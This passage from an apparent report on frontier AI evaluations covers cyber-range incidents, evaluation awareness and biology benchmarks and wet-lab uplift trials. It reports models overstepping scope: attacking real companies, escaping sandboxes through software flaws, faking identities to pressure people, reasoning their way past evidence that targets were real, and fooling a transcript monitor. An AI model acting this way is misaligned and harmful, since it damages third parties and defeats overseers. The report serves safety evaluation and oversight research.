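| Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI | Access that AISI had granted | Acted against real people and organisations, without success |

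These incidents show that skills from exercises work on real targets. According to Anthropic, the models in the first three Claude incidents used basic techniques and did not exploit complex flaws. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Noisy agents can evidently go undetected on systems that nobody is monitoring.

The incidents are a poor measure of how often such attacks succeed, because Anthropic's list contains only runs in which a model gained access. AISI's count includes failures, and all 19 actions in it failed. Some of those actions relied on deceiving people. For example, one agent created fake identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company.

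### Why models took real targets for simulated ones

The Claude models had some reason to be confused. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, and cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a target that looked real was not necessarily real. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written reasoning and concluded that they had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion after experiments in which researchers replayed a run from a chosen point and changed the evidence the model saw.

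Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers gave it clearer signs that the system was real, its behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's behaviour biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

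The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was working on a full replica. It later corrected this mistake and stopped, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

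The confusion partly supports using ranges to measure skill, because the models worked on real systems much as they would have on simulated ones. It also makes it harder to tell how a model would treat a system it knows to be real. Anthropic suspects that training contributes, because many training environments are simulations and an unsure model may lean towards concluding that it is in one.

### The cost of realism

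Real attackers look things up, download tools and contact people, so a realistic test needs outside connections, but each connection is also a way for the model to do harm. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the most they could do. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted without authorisation both at AISI and in Anthropic's own tests, where its outside access was accidental.

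Closing the connections is difficult because the barrier has to withstand the ability being tested. When evaluators test whether a model can find unknown software flaws, the software isolating the model may itself contain such flaws. OpenAI's models got out this way.

Stating a test's limits takes almost no effort, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had specified which systems were in scope. The reruns with Opus 4.7 support this, but Mythos 5's persistence suggests that an instruction alone isn't enough.

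Anthropic has added monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. An existing monitor that checks transcripts after a run would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning from it, it flagged about 50%.

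Some changes make a test more realistic without connecting it to anything outside. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Leaving out the planted route removes one of the main differences between a range and a real network without making the test more dangerous.

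### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize even a lifelike test as a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it, largely distinguish evaluations from real use. This doesn't prove that the model acts on the difference. If it does, it might behave better because it is being tested, or attack more freely because no real person would be harmed.

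Anthropic found evidence of the second effect when it rebuilt the incidents as a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the exercise as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and the people or bots it met as fake in the other 24%. The models were right, and AI-written messages may have revealed the simulation to them, so these rates may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

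After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built its own trap to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. noze reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so at a rate of 48.2%, and Astra at 0.0%. Astra's result may reflect better behaviour or a better ability to recognise traps. The 0.0% offers limited reassurance because Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes less restrained behaviour in other tests.

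All these experiments measure willingness rather than skill, and it remains unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's capability score. An attacker can also tell a model that a real network is an exercise. If no safeguard intervenes, the score of a model that believes it is in an exercise is a fair guide to what that attacker would get. The more serious danger in claiming that a model lacks a capability is that the model may recognise the test and deliberately do badly. The Claude incidents show no sign of this. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

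### Where scores are too high and where they are too low

Cyber tests have mostly overstated what models can do against well-defended systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model at three levels of realism. Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks (91%) at least once. It averaged 59% on scenarios that require a whole attack. On real software and hardware it scored 38%, and it solved none of the seven challenges rated most difficult. The suites are scored differently, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but scores clearly fell as the tests became more realistic.

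The comparison between models was more consistent. Astra's score was 2.2 times Sol's on the scenarios and 2.5 times Sol's on the real systems. Two models are a small sample, but an evaluator would hope to see this kind of consistency before using a cheap test to rank models.

Difficulty grades carried over less well to the real systems. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol's rate rose slightly with each grade, from 14% to 15% to 17%. Some of this may be chance, but an evaluator who saw a model fail at medium challenges could not safely assume it would fail at hard ones. The zero success rate in the top grade may be partly due to the set-up, because Astra broke into hardened targets in OpenAI's own trial.

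Test scores can also understate what a model can do against neglected systems. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its simulated target without finding the flag, which would have scored zero. It then came across the real company and, within about 50 actions, had downloaded the email addresses of all its users. The exercise may have had no valid solution, in which case the failure reflected a broken test rather than a weak model.

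## Biology: writing tests for knowledge that is restricted or unwritten

Cyber evaluators can test attacks on a copy of a program, but biology has no harmless equivalent. Much of the knowledge needed for successful laboratory work on dangerous organisms is secret or has never been written down. Laboratory trials with harmless organisms come closest to the real task, but they are slow and expensive. For most models, the evidence consists of written questions and computer exercises about related, safer work.

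### What a written test can reach

Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus might lack a written protocol that a laboratory or government restricts. An evaluator with access to the protocol could in principle write questions that test for this knowledge. But the questions and their marking guide would then contain the restricted material, so a published test has to cover related material that isn't restricted.

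The person might also lack know-how that scientists rarely publish but could explain if asked, such as which step usually fails and what the failure looks like. A written test can cover this too, if the evaluator gets people who have done the work to write it down.

Written tests can't measure bodily skill. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require, which people learn from hands-on mentoring. Someone who correctly describes a healthy cell culture on a written test may still be unable to keep one alive.

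Tacit knowledge includes both unpublished know-how and physical skill, and people who disagree about whether AI can supply it are often thinking of different kinds.

The table lists four written tests, starting with the one furthest from practical laboratory knowledge. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from OpenAI, and the Claude Mythos 5.1 score comes from Anthropic.

| Test | Basis of the questions | Size | Expert score | Model score |
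|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Topics close to restricted ones | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | Not used as a mark here | Near the maximum by mid-2025 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Published protocols with a planted error | 108 short-answer questions | 54% (80th percentile of 19 people) | Astra: 41.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems written by virologists | 322 questions, some with images | 22.1% (average of 36 people) | Mythos 5.1: 58% |
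| TroubleshootingBench | Unpublished protocols from scientists' own work | 156 short-answer questions | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 people) | Astra: 48.4% |

### Questions on neighbouring topics

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to write questions close to restricted knowledge without publishing it. A question can cover earlier research that the dangerous work would build on (a precursor), a topic just on the safe side of the boundary (a neighbour), or one component of something that is dangerous only as a whole. For biology, the team listed the stages of developing a weapon and wrote questions for most of them, but deliberately included little on releasing an agent. At least two experts from different organisations checked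 each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The first version had 4,157 questions across the three fields and cost more than $200,000.

Li and colleagues argue that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

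The argument about low scores holds only if models that know the restricted topics also tend to know the neighbouring ones. Researchers also use WMDP to test unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a finished model, and this can break that link. Li and colleagues expect a model that has unlearned the precursors to lose much of the dangerous knowledge too. But a developer who trains a model to forget whatever WMDP covers may get a low score and leave some of the restricted knowledge in place. A low score is therefore weaker evidence after unlearning than it is for a model that hasn't been through it.

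Leading models no longer get low scores, so the question hardly arises for them. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that WMDP was largely saturated by June 2025. They also thought many of its questions read like a science quiz.

### Errors planted in published protocols

ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to laboratory work. It is the source of the published-protocol test on which GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of strong experts. Each question describes the failed result of a protocol with a serious error planted in it, and the test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

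The change to short answers made the test much harder. Ho and Berg count the multiple-choice version among the tests that models had nearly mastered by mid-2025. More than a year later, Astra scores below OpenAI's expert mark on the short-answer version, even when OpenAI counts the model's refusals as correct (45.4%). The short-answer version is the better proxy because multiple choice only requires a model to recognise the right correction, and a person with a failed experiment has no list of options.

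The test still differs from the real task because it withholds the correct protocol. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker would have that protocol, because it is public, and could compare it with what went wrong. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that when OpenAI gave models a web browser, it blocked some sources so that they couldn't look up the original. Without the block, the exercise would only test searching. But the block makes the test harder than the real task, while the size of the planted errors makes it easier, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

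Astra's failure on ProtocolQA is therefore poor evidence that it cannot help with a failed experiment. Astra passed OpenAI's other three tests for the High threshold, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards despite this failure.

### Practical problems in virology

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses problems that working virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with a photograph, and gives four to ten statements about it. The photographs come a little closer to testing sense memory than text alone can. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, and left out overtly hazardous material and general molecular biology. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP or ProtocolQA.

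A model gets credit for a question only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Guessing true or false for each statement gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024, compared with one time in four for a guess on WMDP.

The same rule holds down the scores of people who know a lot. Suppose a person judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent. The chance of getting a question with n statements right is then:

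P = pⁿ

If each question has six statements, the experts' average of 22.1% corresponds to a p of about 78%, and Mythos 5.1's 58% to a p of about 91%. The model's score is 2.6 times the experts' score, but its advantage on a single statement would be about 13 percentage points. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and their statements are related, but they suggest caution about headlines that compare the two scores directly.

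The experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, so their scores are a demanding baseline. Anthropic compares models with the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile. This choice no longer matters for leading models, since GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

Differences of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.5%, while SecureBio's best result for it was 53.5%. Versions of the test also differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the text questions from a 279-question version, on which experts scored 21.1%. SecureBio now runs every model with identical settings and publishes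 the results on a dashboard, which removes some of these problems.

SecureBio has built three similar tests that can show what happens as the subject gets closer to the target task. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers basic methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few human pathogens that experts consider especially worrying. World-Class Biology covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

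| Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 68.3% |

In cyber, scores fell as tests became more realistic. In biology, both models scored highest on the test whose subject is closest to a weapon. The tests aren't matched for difficulty, so the order could simply reflect how hard the questions were. But there is no sign that models know harmless biology well and dangerous biology badly, which a developer would have to show to argue that the VCT exaggerates the risk. All four are written tests, so none of them measures physical work, however close its subject is to a weapon.

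Questions closer to the real threat also provoke more refusals. Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of the human-pathogen questions and did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Its score on those few is hard to interpret, because it may have refused the hardest questions or just the most alarming ones. Evaluators who want to use the questions closest to the threat will usually need a helpful-only model to answer them.

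### How TroubleshootingBench gets know-how onto paper

A test of unpublished know-how needs material that models cannot have read. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore asked people with PhDs in relevant fields to write out, step by step, protocols that they had personally used and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to have significantly changed at least several steps.

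Each scientist then imagined carrying out a step badly and described what the experiment would look like afterwards. The question gives the faulty procedure and the disappointing result, and asks what went wrong. Many of the errors concern physical technique, such as preparing a tissue sample. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. After other experts checked them, OpenAI kept 52, with three questions for each.

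The method works because the scientist never has to explain how to do the step well, which may be impossible to put into words. An experienced person can usually describe what happens when someone does it badly, and troubleshooting consists mostly of connecting handling errors to their visible results.

The test captures only part of the skill, however. By the time the model sees a question, an expert has already noticed the symptom, judged that it matters and described it accurately. A novice at the bench may not know what a normal result looks like, and so may never report the detail that would let the model help. This makes the test much easier than the real task, though it is harder in one way, because the model can't ask a follow-up question or request a photograph.

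Like Sol, Astra scored below the expert mark on published protocols and above it on unpublished ones. However, the mark for unpublished protocols is rough. It is the 80th percentile of only 12 people, who each answered one question per protocol, so it depends heavily on two or three of them.

OpenAI believes TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it, because Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 and Astra barely above Sol. It would be strange for a test to saturate at about half marks. Counting Astra's refusals as correct raises its score to 63.5%, so refusals may account for some of the plateau. The rest could be due to faulty answer keys or to problems that models can't solve.

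Ho and Berg faced the same puzzle with the VCT, which Anthropic had called saturated in 2025 because its model had passed the expert average. They thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and it was implausible that half the questions were faulty. Scores have since risen to 58%, which supports their view. Before retiring a test at 48%, an evaluator could give the questions that every model misses to new experts and see whether they agree with the answer key.

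Counting refusals as correct on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge raised GPT-5.4's score by 19 points. It raises Astra's even more, by 27 points, from 63.3% to 90.0%.

### Tasks that a model can do on a computer

Part of the work towards a biological weapon takes place on a computer. For that part, a proxy can be a task of the same kind rather than a question about the work.

Anthropic gives its models two long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio and two other organisations, in which the model plans a complex process from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic chose this threshold itself, and the card gives no expert score for comparison, so it is hard to say what 0.81 means. These tasks are closer to the target in length and subject than the VCT is, but the grader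 assesses a plan, which can get full marks even if no one can carry it out.

Measurements from real experiments on harmless material give evaluators a better answer key for testing how well a model predicts the behaviour of biological designs. Dyno Therapeutics works on adeno-associated virus (AAV), which doesn't cause disease and is used to deliver gene therapy. It gave Anthropic 1,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, and the model has to predict which will assemble properly. The variants are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

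Mythos 5.1 met Anthropic's threshold on this test, while Astra missed OpenAI's on another version of it, mostly because the thresholds differ. Anthropic checks whether the model, using its own knowledge, does better than a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins. OpenAI gives its model 5,000 labelled examples and requires a rank correlation of 0.600 between predictions and measurements. Astra reaches 0.528, well above ESM-2's 0.288. OpenAI treats reaching its higher threshold as a sign of Critical capability, whereas Anthropic is looking for an early warning. Both thresholds are defensible, but a reader who saw only "passed" and "failed" would wrongly conclude that one model was much better than the other.

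Another Dyno task uses RNA sequences whose function the model doesn't know. The model must find patterns in the data and design sequences that score well. On both prediction and design, Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test, most of whom Dyno had met while hiring in a competitive job market. Because the model doesn't know what the sequences do, a good result may reflect skill with data more than knowledge of biology.

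OpenAI has added three proxies, all based on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve over a 30-day experiment. In another, it predicts how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. The third concerns how viruses enter cells and draws on an experiment that used viruses unable to reproduce. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI set those thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and describes them as preliminary.

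Such exercises can easily go wrong. In one that OpenAI has just retired, the model had to find which of five protein designs would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model in training inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would.

The DNA-design test is the weakest of the digital proxies, and Anthropic itself doubts its link to biological viability. Mythos 5.1 met every requirement for only one of ten targets. Under Anthropic's rules that isn't even a low level of concern, but it offers little reassurance when the test may not predict whether a design is viable. Checking the designs would mean making them. For the gene-therapy virus, someone had already done the experiment, and it was safe to do. Evaluators should usually prefer a harmless organism with real measurements to a dangerous one with a computed grade.

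SecureBio's agent tests suggest that models do well on digital work that is already well documented. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results where the task needed biological creativity. SecureBio's later test of Sol included rebuilding published AI tools for biology from the papers that described them, and Sol recovered 82% of the tools' original performance on average. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol could give experts meaningful help, but they still had to guide it because its judgement was limited.

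### Planning exercises with experts

Anthropic's crop-disease exercise tested whether biologists without the relevant speciality could do a specialist's work with the model's help. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The exercise stood in for planning an attack, and the evaluators made it harmless by asking for a defence instead.

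Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best of the other teams beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closes the gap between non-specialists and specialists, though specialists keep a small advantage. For example, the specialists noticed that several resistance genes in the same plan would interfere with each other, which the model missed.

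Five teams are too few to support much more than that. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't measure uplift. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model, but people are poor judges of what they would have managed without help.

Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. In one conversation, they described the samples and research aim of a study with unpublished results, and asked what experiments to do. The model's plan largely matched what the researchers had gone on to do. This is a single case, but any laboratory with unpublished work could cheaply check a model's planning in the same way, without handling anything dangerous.

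### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Leading models now do better than most experts on know-how that people can write down. How worrying that is depends on how much of the difficulty of creating a biological threat lies outside such know-how.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies biological weapons programmes and teaches at George Mason University. According to the university's summary of her view (George Mason University, 2024), policy experts wrongly apply a framework from nuclear weapons, in which the main obstacle is scarce material. She thinks the main obstacle in biology is knowledge, and that expertise from civilian work does not transfer easily.

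*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, draws its strongest evidence from two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other sites had to produce. The sites received detailed protocols and samples, but their staff could not make the weapons until the designers came to work beside them. At one site, production took five years. Even after the designers' visit, adapting the protocol to local equipment and conditions took three years of experiments.

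She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some personal skill is unconscious, so the person who has it could not describe it. Teams hold knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning. TroubleshootingBench tests none of this, and a laboratory trial in which novices work alone would miss the knowledge that teams hold.

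In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work in 2011 without formal expertise. They also review past efforts to document how to construct viruses, and conclude that words can convey what they call the elements of success, such as how to obtain materials and carry out procedures. In long dialogues, three models from 2024 gave guidance that Brent and McKelvey judged accurate.

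An earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), also argues that existing benchmarks overlook how AI can help people who already have some skill as well as those who have none.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers the argument from words by saying that even perfect instructions don't give the reader laboratory skill or the experience to adapt them to local conditions, and that novices can't tell when an AI model's guidance is wrong. She also describes how sensitive living organisms are to handling and contamination, which is a reason to doubt that the Norwegian case, which involved chemistry, carries over to biology. The dialogues with the three models show that the researchers thought the guidance was good, but not that a novice could succeed with it.

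The Soviet cases are also limited as evidence, because they show that the written protocols were incomplete but not that nobody could have completed them. The visiting scientists could answer questions about a failed batch, which a fixed document can't do. A model can also answer such questions, and the VCT and TroubleshootingBench scores suggest that it often does so well. The history doesn't make clear how much the visitors helped by answering questions and how much by demonstrating techniques by hand.

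The two sides are also partly discussing different tasks. The Soviet sites had to produce a finished weapon, while Brent and McKelvey's test case covers an early stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the focus on an early stage a mistake, because production, stabilisation and delivery each need different skills. The University of Cambridge has published a similar warning that assessments concentrate on design, although every weapon developer must do repeated physical testing.

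Ho and Berg take a position between the two. They accept that multiple-choice tests and text-based trials don't measure hands-on skill, and that the tests barely assess access to a well-equipped laboratory. But they doubt that hands-on skill matters as much as the sceptics think, because virologists who discuss these risks don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Many people also already have access to laboratories. In their view, it would be reassuring if a model did badly on the existing tests, but a high score doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards in 2025 without proof that its model was dangerous.

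That still seems the most reasonable reading, although models have improved a great deal since. Higher scores have made it very hard to argue that a model is safe because it lacks written or explainable knowledge, but they provide almost no evidence about hands-on lab skill.

Anthropic's expert testing of Mythos 5.1 supports part of each side's case. The model made order-of-magnitude errors and presented guesses as figures, and users who knew how to challenge it caught such mistakes more often than other users, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about novices. But the biologists gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. This fits Brent and McKelvey's complaint that skilled users are overlooked. A test that compares models with experts does not measure how much better an expert becomes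 with a model's help.

Each side wants different evidence. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that follow the structure of the whole task, to show which elements of success a model can supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch scientists use AI in real experiments and record where they get stuck. Ho and Berg want more physical trials, but warn that a simple task in a ready-made laboratory would exaggerate the model's help, while a short trial could miss what a determined person would achieve with more time.

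## Biology: running laboratory trials with harmless organisms

Wet-lab trials, in which people do real laboratory work on a harmless organism, can test the hands-on skill that written questions miss. The results leave little room for opinion because scientists measure what participants produce, such as whether their cells survive, rather than how well they can describe the procedure.

### What a harmless virus keeps and loses

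The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. The novices in the trial worked with AAV, the gene-therapy virus that Dyno Therapeutics uses in its computer test. Producing AAV takes several skills also needed to make a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence, including keeping human cells alive and uncontaminated, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting DNA into cells so that they produce virus.

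AAV can't replicate on its own, which makes it safer for beginners to handle. Biologists also generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. The trial required only a small sample and didn't test large-scale production, stabilisation or delivery.

The researchers reduced the danger further by separating the tasks. Participants made the virus from ready-made DNA instead of the DNA they had assembled, so nobody practised a complete route from sequence to virus. This also made the trial easier than the real task, because a flaw in someone's assembled DNA couldn't ruin their virus later.

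### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their safety classifiers switched off.

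Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. Their instructions gave a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to find a method, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked, but staff gave them no technical help. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

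| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The model group did slightly worse on the main measure, success at all three core tasks. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues made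 several comparisons and did not correct for their number.

The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in people's skill and the tasks' difficulty. They estimated that AI models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance. The interval's upper limit may still be the trial's most useful figure, because it suggests that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely.

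The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. But a separate analysis of how far people got in each task also found a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped. Models seem to have helped novices start the tasks and get further through them, but rarely to finish them.

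### Why nine completions settle little

In the main comparison, four people finished the core sequence with models and five finished without them. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. (The combined estimate has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

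The nine may also have been unusually able. If success at DNA assembly and success at virus production were unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. Four did in one group and five in the other, which suggests that the same few people tended to succeed at both tasks. Random assignment balances able people between groups on average, but it can easily put one or two more of them in one group.

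Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them, and a trial of 150 people would very probably have detected that difference. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, an evaluator would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial of the original size could probably still detect a rise of 15 percentage points. The design is therefore better for detecting a large jump in ability than for ruling out a modest one.

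Outside experts also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off with 30% and 40%, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, but evaluators who rely on specialists to set a trial's difficulty may want to run a larger pilot as well.

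The definition of success can also change such a small count. After the trial, but before anyone had matched results to groups, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had supplied too little DNA for the original target to be realistic. The correction was reasonable and, being blind, couldn't favour either group, but it probably affected who counted among the nine.

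### How hard the task should be

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model.

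On the first attempt, one of the five people in the internet group finished, compared with three of the five in the model group. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the model group. A laboratory test confirmed the protein in two samples from the internet group and three from the model group. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

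Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy. They recommend one that almost nobody can finish without a model, so that there is room for a model to improve the results. Active Site's core sequence came close to meeting that condition, but its main comparison was still weak because almost nobody finished with a model either. A useful task also has to be feasible with a model's help, and an evaluator can't know in advance whether a task that meets both conditions exists for a given model.

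Their other advice helps with this problem. They suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one, so that every participant provides evidence about every segment and the evaluator can see where the model helps. They also suggest making an easy task harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. But a model that is good at spotting wrong labels isn't necessarily good at the work an attacker would need to do.

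They go further and argue that uplift studies should aim for rich description and give up formal significance tests. Description did show how the help fails. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer claiming that a model gives no meaningful help needs to state how large an effect the study could have missed, and description can't provide that figure.

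### Bad advice or unskilled hands

People can fail a laboratory trial for reasons other than a lack of hands-on skill. In Active Site's DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the trial's original records, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the difficulty seemed to be in the laboratory work.

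Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested the right pieces along with others, but then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 were using a wrong combination and another four had the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice.

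If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people, or 32% of the model group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed the models' mistakes may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that better advice from the models could have produced a clear difference on this task, even if the novices' hand skills had not improved.

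The reanalysis weakens a common interpretation of the trial, that the novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge. Hands-on skill may still matter, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach failed. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach things that a written answer doesn't.

### A much larger effect on a computer

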